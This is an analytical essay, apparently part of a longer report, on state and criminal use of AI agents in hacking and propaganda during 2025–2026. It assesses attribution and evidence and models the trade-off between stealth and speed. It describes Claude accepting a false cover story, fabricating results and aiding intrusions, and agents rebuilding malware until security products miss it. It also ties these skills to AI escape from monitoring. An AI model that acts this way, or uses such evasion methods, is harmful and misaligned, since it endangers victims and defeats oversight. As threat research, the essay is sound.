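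Anthropic did not claim that the campaign ran without people. Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description seems about right. The exact percentage deserves little weight, but the reported division of work is believable because it includes both the hours of unsupervised activity and the points where people stepped in.

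### Whether a handful of break-ins is a poor result

Bell took "a handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets, a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent. He suggested that either the victims' defences had worked well or the AI-driven approach had serious limits. There is no human team's success rate to compare this with, and large technology companies and governments are probably among the harder targets. Anthropic counted only the break-ins it could validate, so there may have been others.

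How bad a 13 percent success rate is depends on what the group wanted. An agency that had to get into one particular ministry would fail 87 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, an agency that wanted data from any of 30 companies would have a better than 98 percent chance of getting into at least one. The group could tolerate many failures because Claude could work on several targets at once and each took little of the operators' time.

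### Anthropic's interest in the story

Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* that such disclosures had improved Anthropic's reputation, because the hackers' choice of Claude made the model look powerful and reporting them made the company look responsible. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

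Anthropic did have something to gain. In testimony describing the campaign, Graham also asked Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to expand government testing of AI models. But LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake, because it had released open-weight models of its own. And the report describes Claude accepting a false cover story, inventing results and helping to break into real organisations before Anthropic stopped it, details that a marketing department might have preferred to leave out. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want outside checks, but they don't explain why it would make up those details.

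### Who was behind it

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein said its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham said they also took lunch breaks. Working hours are weak evidence by themselves, since other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could fake its hours. Evidence about the infrastructure would be more convincing, but Anthropic hasn't published it. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that records disputes involving AI companies.

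Some experts wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could have built something in-house, and that Anthropic was far more likely to catch it than the developer of an open model would be. She suspected that the group wanted Washington to see what it could do. That is possible, but a group that wanted attention had little reason to disguise its traffic and spread its work over many accounts. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent.

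If Graham is right, the group accepted a higher risk of discovery to get a more capable model. Some state buyers would then value general ability more than secrecy, at least for part of their work. Selling access to such a model could also draw spies away from private systems that no developer monitors.

### Later corroboration

Graham testified under oath, which adds some weight to Anthropic's account. However, he works for Anthropic, and the security investor Michael Coates, who discussed the campaign at the same hearing, relied on the company's report. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus", but the data behind the entry also cite Anthropic as the source.

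No victim or government appears to have published independent evidence of the campaign. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, gave senators an example of AI-aided hacking in March 2026, she chose a different case, an August 2025 data-extortion operation whose targets included healthcare providers and religious institutions (Defense One, 2026). Governments often have reasons to keep intelligence secret, so this silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account.

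In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now worked the same way. Publicly available software reproduced much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 had built. These later cases make the account of the 2025 campaign much more plausible, although Anthropic is also the source for them. The September report also called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds less certain than "high confidence" but may just be looser wording.

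Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time, and security experts largely applauded, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). The company still gave no overall figures for how much misuse it was finding.

### What Anthropic could and couldn't see

A developer can see what an attacker asks its model to do and how the model responds. The developer can also connect attacks on several victims when they come from related accounts.

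But Anthropic could see little of the work that people did outside Claude. An operator could have checked a password by hand, asked another company's model for advice or spent a day studying stolen files without leaving any trace in Claude's records. The true human share of the work may therefore be higher than 10 to 20 percent. Claude also made false claims of success, so its account of a break-in isn't enough to prove that the break-in happened.

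Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic can't confirm it from records of Claude's use. GTG-1002 could have moved its scaffold to an open-weight model after losing its accounts, and Anthropic would have no direct way of knowing.

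## State-linked espionage and influence campaigns reported in 2026

Later cases help show whether GTG-1002 was typical of what states want from AI agents. In 2026, several groups with suspected links to Russia or China handed long stretches of hacking to agents. A Russia-linked group automated its stealth, while China-linked groups using a free scaffold called ARTEX gave up much of their stealth for speed.

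### Malware that agents rebuilt

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most extensive espionage case concerns a group labeled GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz".

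The group's targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that may appear only in the group's plans or reconnaissance.

The confirmed thefts were still serious. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking the kit apart and learned about a product the maker hadn't announced. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi to reach the devices of guests connected with Ukraine.

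The group used AI at every stage. Agents researched targets, sent false messages, watched for victims who fell for them and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, agents changed the malware and retested it until none did, and the new version then went into use.

GTG-20006 is the clearest known case of an espionage group wanting automated stealth. Many groups hide their tools, but this one built a standing system solely to keep its tools hidden, which it would have had no reason to do if it didn't care about being discovered.

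Using AI agents to rebuild hacking tools helps a group most against well-defended targets. If a tool works for T days before defenders learn to recognise it and takes R days to replace, the group has a working tool for a share T/(T + R) of the time. As an illustration, if each tool lasts 30 days and human programmers need 10 days to replace it, the share is 75 percent, and agents that finish in an hour raise it to almost 100. If defenders recognise each tool after two days, the agents raise the share from 17 percent to 98. Rebuilding a tool doesn't restore access that defenders have already shut off.

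The rebuilding also avoided the difficulty of scoring stealth, because a security product immediately returns a result that a machine can read. An agency could in principle use the same results to train a model. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that GTG-20006 did so, and the group used ordinary Claude models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

The agents were hiding a piece of software and did not need to hide their own activity. An AI trying to escape its developers would have to conceal its activity from people who can read its logs. Altering a program until it gets past a monitor is a related but narrower skill. It is also easier to get past known security products than past an analyst who is looking for an intruder. The group's choice of model also undid some of its secrecy, because Anthropic could see the work meant to hide the malware.

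Microsoft also described the hotel attacks in July 2026, and Google reported in May that malware from suspected Russia-linked hackers contained AI-generated decoy code, which helps it avoid detection. Only Anthropic has reported evidence that agents ran the rebuilding by themselves.

### The students in Changsha

GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic describes it as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, China. They targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. They took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They also accessed a retailer's live systems and showed they could change them.

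Much of GTG-10007's work continued while its members were away. Agents studied security and network products for flaws, wrote code to exploit what they found, and tested it on copies of the products in the group's laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real. Carlini and colleagues could confirm only about a third of the flaws an older Claude model reported, though GTG-10007's laboratory tests should have removed many false reports.

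In this research, the group mainly targeted a product that companies install to detect intruders, and it confirmed several previously unknown flaws. Such a flaw might help an intruder get in or stay unnoticed. Many legitimate businesses also want to find flaws, so demand for this work is not limited to intruders, but it can help them stay hidden.

The group also ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites, including American military pages, contract notices and social media. Other agents summarised and scored the material in the style of intelligence reports and sent it to a portal. Anthropic says no human was in the loop. But most of this material was public, so a mistake would have done little harm. The collection agents are good evidence that somebody wanted agents to work unattended, but weaker evidence that they wanted agents able to act alone inside a victim's network.

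Two of the operators were undergraduates studying computing. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't name a government sponsor, but it says the collection matched the priorities of state intelligence. A portal full of intelligence summaries suggests that they were written for an audience.

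Other details count against state direction. The group's targets included more than a dozen Chinese companies, and its members did all their hands-on hacking against victims in China. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to order that. The students might have been practising, building a collection of security flaws to show employers, or looking for something to sell.

A state can still create demand without giving anyone an order. If security companies with government customers hire people who can find zero-days, an ambitious student has a reason to build an automated system for finding them. The state may then get a trained recruit, and perhaps the flaws, without having paid for either. However, an offensive security job at a private company can also mean testing clients' defences with their permission. GTG-10007 is therefore reasonable evidence of a market for offensive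 skill that extends to undergraduates, but it shouldn't count as a case of a Chinese agency buying an autonomous agent.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

The evidence from Taiwan came from a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 of the attacker's own files, which the Israeli AI company Dream found while tracking hackers, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The files showed a scaffold made from two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Dream therefore didn't need help from the underlying model's developer to study how the agents divided the work.

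SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes an attack that lasted about four days in early July 2026. It came in 12 waves, with up to eight agents working in parallel, each on its own target or technique. When one route failed, the agents tried another. They mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

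The targets included Taiwan's justice ministry, according to Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026). The attack later spread to the nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some of the government's technology suppliers. eCommerceNews Asia, summarising Dream's research, adds that the operation set up persistent access on a government web application. This is weak evidence that the attackers wanted to stay in the system, but the published accounts don't establish how long the access lasted.

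Dream and Taiwan's government described the human role differently. Dream called the attack autonomous from end to end. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called it a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents. Both descriptions could be accurate. Twelve waves in four days is one every eight hours, so a person could have read the results and adjusted the plan between waves while the agents worked alone within each one. Each side also had a reason to favor its version, since Dream sells AI to governments and benefits if the attack seems frightening, while the ministry was defending its own record. The ministry said the affected bodies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

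Neither the attack nor the GTG-1002 campaign required new methods. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that every confirmed route in the attack relied on familiar weaknesses in logins and software interfaces.

There is little evidence of Chinese state involvement. Outside experts suspect hackers from China, and Taiwan's ministry said the attack came from overseas, but neither the ministry nor Dream confirmed which country. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that the operator used Chinese. That is weak evidence, especially since TechRadar refers to a form of written Chinese common in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The targets suggest espionage, but a criminal could also steal personnel records to sell.

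The operator also doesn't seem to have been very careful, since a security company obtained its whole working archive. A spy service that valued secrecy above all would probably not have let that happen.

### ARTEX and the price of speed

Groups that want a scaffold can now adapt an existing one instead of building their own. A Chinese engineer released ARTEX as a cyberdefence tool in the summer of 2026, and hackers adapted it for attacks, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). ARTEX contains no model, so users connect it to one from elsewhere. Its developer withdrew the public code in October, but copies still circulate.

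The best-documented ARTEX campaign is by a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. American targets included companies in the defence, nuclear and semiconductor industries.

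CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine break-ins, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026). That is under 5 percent of the targets, a lower rate than GTG-1002's "handful" out of 30. But foreign ministries are valuable espionage targets, and a person only had to direct a hierarchy of agents. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for planning alone, according to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026). At an illustrative 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420, which is little compared with the value of a foreign ministry's files.

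Vapor Panda used DeepSeek for much of the work, which made it harder for an American AI company to disrupt the campaign as Anthropic had disrupted GTG-1002's. CrowdStrike still found the campaign, and it recovered records of the agents' actions because the server controlling them intermittently exposed its files. These records are better evidence for CrowdStrike's findings than guesses based on the speed of the attacks, though Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had confirmed those findings.

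Other state-linked groups adopted ARTEX quickly. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a state-sponsored Chinese group, used it against hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some. According to Constantin, US officials said in December that hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX to breach systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. It wasn't clear how significant the breaches were. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* also links the tool to financially motivated campaigns, so its use in an attack doesn't prove that a state was behind it.

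Google also saw a move towards scaffolds that run several agents at once. In September, according to SecurityBrief US, Google reported that a China-linked espionage group had tried to use its Gemini model to design one that would observe a target's network and reason about what to do next. By 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers increasingly using autonomous scaffolds. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state groups and criminals were adopting them.

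These scaffolds don't fit well with the prediction that espionage rewards stealth. Joseph Lin of Twenty, an American company that sells offensive tools, said of ARTEX that "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". Google similarly said that automated tools, including the exploit_agent used by Russian-speaking hackers, leave noisy traces, according to Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Vapor Panda's agents, however, made some effort to stay hidden. Trent says they deliberately avoided computers that ran monitoring software. Of these cases, this comes closest to an agent acting stealthily itself, rather than producing stealthy software.

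A spy might reasonably accept noisier intrusions. Under the formula v/d, raising the daily chance of discovery from 1 to 10 percent cuts the average stay from 100 days to 10, but a group that breaks into ten times as many equally useful targets still collects as much. Speed matters even more if the most valuable files are already there on the first day. The formula doesn't account for how discovery warns other defenders. CrowdStrike's report and an FBI advisory described what to look for, so each noisy intrusion may shorten the next.

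Noisy agents may also be overrepresented among known cases, since investigators are more likely to find them than quiet ones. Chinese spies still stay inside networks for long periods. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes another China-linked group that got into one network in late 2023 and that the company identified only in the summer of 2025. The tools it describes are conventional malware. If ordinary software can keep a spy inside a network for a year and a half, an agency can use noisy agents to break in and much simpler software to stay there.

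### Influence campaigns and deception

Influence campaigns create demand for deception because they depend on their audience believing something false, often about who is speaking. Anthropic's September report covers nine such campaigns, some run by governments and others by private companies working for clients.

In one campaign, GTG-04001, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare material for the radio station Lengo Songo. The operator supplied topics and talking points, which Claude turned into scripts and posts that favoured Russia and attacked France. The operator also told Claude to avoid stylistic habits that would reveal AI writing, and listeners heard what sounded like the work of local journalists.

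Claude also helped manage the staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia's forces there, and it recommended which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scoring of employees was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to stories from anonymous sources.

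Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, the influence branch of the Russian mercenary group Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps. This is among the better-supported attributions in the report, because outside investigators at All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the original tip and independently confirmed who the people were. Anthropic also cites an assessment that the SVR took control of Politology in late 2023. If that assessment and the link between GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard are both right, the same Russian service had people using Claude to steal secrets and to spread propaganda.

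GTG-54002 was a commercial operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed it. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real ones with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers.

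Anthropic thinks some customers may have had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. It describes a heavy focus on Congo, but the 318 articles on that subject were less than 4 percent of the total. The network's Congolese page was its most shared, which is better evidence of such a stake. The customers could have included a government, but also a mining company or a political party.

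Most of the articles drew little observable response from real people. Anthropic put the network in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. GTG-04001 reached the fourth category because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Wagner had created that station in 2017, before Claude existed. Other cases also suggest that finding an audience is harder than producing text. In GTG-24015, Russian state media staff put Claude's writing on established channels, and some of it went on air, but one Telegram post that Anthropic could match to it had only about 2,000 views.

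These campaigns paid for fluent writing in many languages, imitation of a given style and believable invented authors. Ordinary publishers and advertisers already pay for most of that. People chose the lies, and Claude followed their instructions, sometimes after objecting. It did not mislead its operator about its own aims in any of these examples. An AI with aims of its own could use the same writing skills, but demand for propaganda does little to explain how it would acquire such aims.

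Influence campaigns also give a model poor feedback. GTG-20006 could find out immediately whether a security product had caught its malware, but a propagandist has to wait for readers and can't easily tell whether they believe what they read or are just clicking. Some propagandists don't measure readers at all. GTG-84005, a platform that an Istanbul company built to manipulate Malaysian elections, had dashboards that counted the likes and views its own fake accounts produced. A developer would learn very little about persuasion from those numbers.

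### What people kept for themselves

Across its cases, Anthropic found that people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit from them, though the division of work between people and AI varied a good deal.

| Case | Work left largely to AI | Work people kept | Evidence of a state sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Rebuilding detected malware, renewing stolen access, copying cloud files on a schedule | Each choice of target, refining the agents' instructions | Fairly strong, though Anthropic's wording is cautious |
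| GTG-10007 | Searching for flaws, collecting and summarising public material | Building the system, using its results, hands-on intrusions | Weak |
| Taiwan attack | Mapping systems, breaking into accounts, choosing new routes | Some conventional hacking, according to Taiwan's ministry | Weak |
| Vapor Panda | Planning and running intrusions in parallel | Directing the agents | Moderate, from CrowdStrike's analysis |
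| GTG-04001 | Drafting scripts, contracts and staff assessments | Topics, talking points, most planning, broadcasting | Strong |
| GTG-54002 | Writing and rewriting articles to a fixed format | Political slant, which followed the client | None |

In Anthropic's cases, the agents with the least supervision mostly worked where mistakes had minor consequences. A failed attempt to rebuild malware or exploit a product in a laboratory alerts nobody, and an agent that misreads a public web page while collecting information doesn't cause a diplomatic crisis. The condition g > pC predicts this pattern, because the expected loss from an error is close to zero. GTG-20006 did let scheduled jobs renew stolen access and copy victims' files without human involvement, but those jobs repeated steps that had already worked.

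The comparison with criminals supports the same conclusion. Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy, because a person made each targeting decision, and puts two criminal groups and a lone activist at the most autonomous end. States have more to lose from a mistake. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how states and criminals usually differ.

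The Taiwan attack and the ARTEX campaigns fit less well. Agents made many choices inside live government networks, where an error could have had diplomatic consequences. The operators may have thought the risk was small because governments rarely retaliate severely for espionage. They might also have been contractors who would face few of the consequences. In that case, C would be low for the person running the agent even if it was high for the state, and the state's caution would restrain the agent only if the state supervised its contractors closely.

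The cases support several predictions about what spies would value. GTG-20006 automated both stealth and continued access, GTG-10007 searched for flaws almost continuously, and several groups wanted agents that could work for hours or days without help. But they seem to have wanted this mainly to save labour, rather than to avoid contact that might expose the agent. Where investigators identified a group's models, they were commercial, and agents that depend on a remote model have to stay in contact with it. The small, self-sufficient agent that spies should in theory want on a victim's machine hasn't appeared in these cases.

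None of these groups visibly asked for an agent that copied itself or resisted its operators. GTG-20006's agents came closest to acquiring resources, since they registered web addresses and set up servers for the group's false messages, but they did this for their operators, using resources the operators controlled.

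## Criminal and unattributed intrusions run by AI agents

Criminals have less to lose from an agent's mistakes than governments do, so they should be quicker to let agents work alone. By mid-2026, several criminals were doing so for at least part of an intrusion. Most of their agents were fast and fairly easy to notice.

### Criminal uses in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which files to take, suggested ransoms based on the victims' finances, and wrote the demands. Carlini and colleagues had predicted that AI would tailor threats to each victim, as it did here. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding",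 in which people ask an AI for a program and barely look at the code. The criminal still directed the work more closely, though, than GTG-1002's operators did later that year.

The same report described someone selling ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for a package and apparently couldn't have made it work without Claude. The packages included features for getting past security products, so the buyers were paying for some stealth. But the packages were ordinary software, and Claude was involved only before the sale.

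North Korean workers also used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies under false identities, and the profits went to the North Korean government. According to Anthropic, some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help. Such a worker earns a wage every day until the employer finds out, so the value of the deception follows the spy's formula, v/d. The scheme is an exception to the prediction that states don't need AI to earn them money, since sanctions leave North Korea short of money. But the workers used Claude as an assistant, and each false identity still needed a person behind it.

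### From one stolen token to a victim's whole cloud

A year later, criminals were leaving much more of the work to agents. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic used the label GTG-50014 for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The affiliates had their own tools and habits, but Anthropic concluded they belonged to the same overall operation.

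Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside. The affiliates then tested what they found and graded some of it for resale.

After breaking into a company's network, an operator typically gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data. The AI explored the systems, wrote and ran its own scripts, and kept trying until it had finished. Anthropic says the operators very often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. The ability to make sense of an unfamiliar network without expert help would also be useful in a takeover. Ordinary businesses want agents with this ability too, because their own systems are often just as confusing.

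In one case, attackers used a single stolen developer token (a code that lets software log in as its owner) to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a separate case, an affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

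The 2,100 sets are a better measure of the damage than of the agents' skill, because they came from a session store, the database in which a service records who is logged in. An intruder who reaches it can copy many sets at once. "Nearly all" has the same weakness as the 80 to 90 percent figure for GTG-1002, because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. The speed is more informative, since three hours leaves little time for a person to study the victim's systems or for defenders to react.

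Affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the car chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this was true.

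The affiliates also created new credentials so that they would keep their access when a victim changed its passwords. That doesn't fit the prediction that fast thieves have little use for persistence, which was based on thieves who take the data and leave. The affiliates also sold access, which is valuable only while it works, and used one company's systems to reach its customers. The security company CloudSEK found another criminal in this trade, a Russian-speaking seller of network access who used an autonomous testing agent to help with reconnaissance and break-ins.

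### Other criminals and a lone activist

Another criminal in Anthropic's report, the Russian-speaking GTG-50020, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5–2.5 million for it. The criminal ran two systems of agents. In one, a person listed the targets, and agents looked for ways in and retested whatever they found. In the other, agents searched live web applications for flaws and exploited them without human supervision.

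GTG-50020 also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, with automated steps and paid services to get through the identity checks. Models couldn't reliably pass such checks in February, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But criminals can apparently pay for part of the help the models need, at least for some kinds of account.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites. Agents also copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including users' political opinions. On one site the activist hid a backdoor among font files and tampered with the backups, presumably so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Someone monitoring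 political opponents has much the same reasons as a spy to value stealth and persistent access, and AI let this activist seek both without a spy agency's staff.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's investigators found a similar reliance on agents in an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used those systems to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. After getting in, the attacker built the scaffold from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents.

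Accounts differ on how much of the plan came from the AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out the campaign. SiliconANGLE adds that prewritten playbooks drove the scanning and theft, so the agents probably filled in the details of an existing outline. They did fix technical problems and switch between internet addresses on their own, which an operator would otherwise have had to do.

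The campaign's traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. This gave the attacker some concealment without needing an agent that was good at hiding. Thieves can often get enough stealth from where an attack comes from, so they have less reason to pay for a stealthier agent.

### What exploit_agent did without people

In November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, a system its analysts had found on an exposed server. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the system linked several agents to a mix of leading commercial models and models running locally. The agents attacked N-days, which are flaws that have already been made public. They compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it.

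The server also held stolen victim data, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely. The data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Comments in the files were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a state, and the language alone can't show whether the operator was a criminal or a spy.

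Press accounts disagree about how much of the attack AI carried out without people. Otto reported that Google believed AI had run the entire attack with no human involvement. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* made a similar claim. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, described only the step from patch to exploit.

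The wording of Google's own report supports Riley's narrower reading. It says attackers used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", which covers only the early stages of an intrusion. The sentence doesn't say that agents also searched the victims' systems, chose what to steal and copied it out. The stolen data shows that someone or something did this, but a person could have used the scripts on the server as easily as an agent could. Someone also had to supply the keys for the AI models, and a comment in the configuration file called the system a "pilot".

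Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) states that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting the company's own defence product. The more limited claim in the technical report deserves more weight.

Even on the narrow reading, exploit_agent removed a human step that most other systems kept. GTG-1002's operators had to enter each target, but a new patch was enough to start exploit_agent. Speed is especially valuable here because fewer sites remain vulnerable as victims install the patch. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable sites install it every ten days. An exploit that is ready after one day can reach 93 percent of the sites that were vulnerable at the start, compared with half for one that takes ten days.

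Events in 2026 suggest that AI can work at this pace, though not reliably. Riley reports that researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print servers within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who had probably also used AI hit hundreds of organisations. But Otto reports that when vendors patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days and most didn't work. An unattended system can try a bad exploit and move on, though each failed attempt uses a little computing power and leaves another trace for defenders to find.

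### Earlier claims to be first

For most of 2026, Google had been cautious about describing attacks as autonomous. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in April the company said fully agentic mass attacks were not yet widely visible. In May, Google announced the first working zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale but that their own mistakes probably interfered. In September, Google said it still hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

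Dream had already called July's attack on Taiwan autonomous from end to end. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an agent that the security company Hunt.io found in the same month, mapping a government ministry's network by itself. This is a narrower claim than Dream's, because mapping a network is only one stage of an attack.

CloudSEK made a broader claim about a thief who mainly targeted cryptocurrency organisations. It said the thief set tasks for a fleet of agents over the messaging service Telegram, but the agents ran the whole intrusion unattended. CloudSEK worked from the thief's own files, including transcripts of the agents' sessions and a command history. These records are better evidence of who did what than the speed of an attack.

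GTG-50020 is the most direct challenge to Google's claim. This criminal's agents were already finding and exploiting flaws in live systems without supervision before Anthropic stopped the activity, which it had done by the end of August. exploit_agent was therefore probably not the first system to find and exploit flaws without a person, though it may still have been the first known to do so continuously from newly published patches.

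### The traces agents leave

Most of these agents left plenty of evidence. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Agents broke into several kinds of computer system using standard tools, but left distinct traces. When an agent uses standard tools, defenders can't recognise it by its tools alone and have to look at how it uses them.

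Code can also show signs of AI authorship, such as the invented severity score and textbook formatting in the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May. These signs help investigators after an intrusion but are less useful for stopping one, and an operator could remove many of them by asking the model to write differently. GTG-20006 had already automated a harder task by having agents rebuild its malware until security products no longer detected it.

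Investigators found exploit_agent, the agent in Thailand and the thief CloudSEK reported because each operator had left files on an open server. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server address and several Telegram credentials. Agents need written instructions and often keep records of their work, so a careless operator can expose an unusually complete account of an attack. A careful operator using the same software might never appear in such reports, so the known cases are a poor guide to how well the best criminals hide.

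### Trading stealth for speed

Markovic quotes Google's judgement that these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". The payoff model suggests this is a good trade for a thief. With a discovery rate of 0.02 a day, a theft that takes 30 days has a 55 percent chance of finishing before it is discovered. A faster theft has at least as good a chance if the discovery rate rises by a smaller factor than the time falls. The table applies this to the times in the cases above.

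| Time the theft takes | Discovery rate at which it only matches the 30-day theft | Increase over 0.02 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4.8 a day | 240 times |
| 6 hours | 2.4 a day | 120 times |
| 34 hours | 0.42 a day | 21 times |

An agent that finishes in three hours can therefore be very easy to detect and still be worth using. Extortionists have even less reason to avoid detection, because they tell the victim about the theft when they demand money.

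Criminal demand for stealth depends a good deal on how quickly defenders respond. If automated defences discovered intruders at a rate of one an hour, a three-hour theft would finish only 5 percent of the time. An agent that halved the rate of discovery would raise this to 22 percent, so stealth would be worth paying for. Halving the length of the theft would help exactly as much, and a thief would presumably choose whichever was easier.

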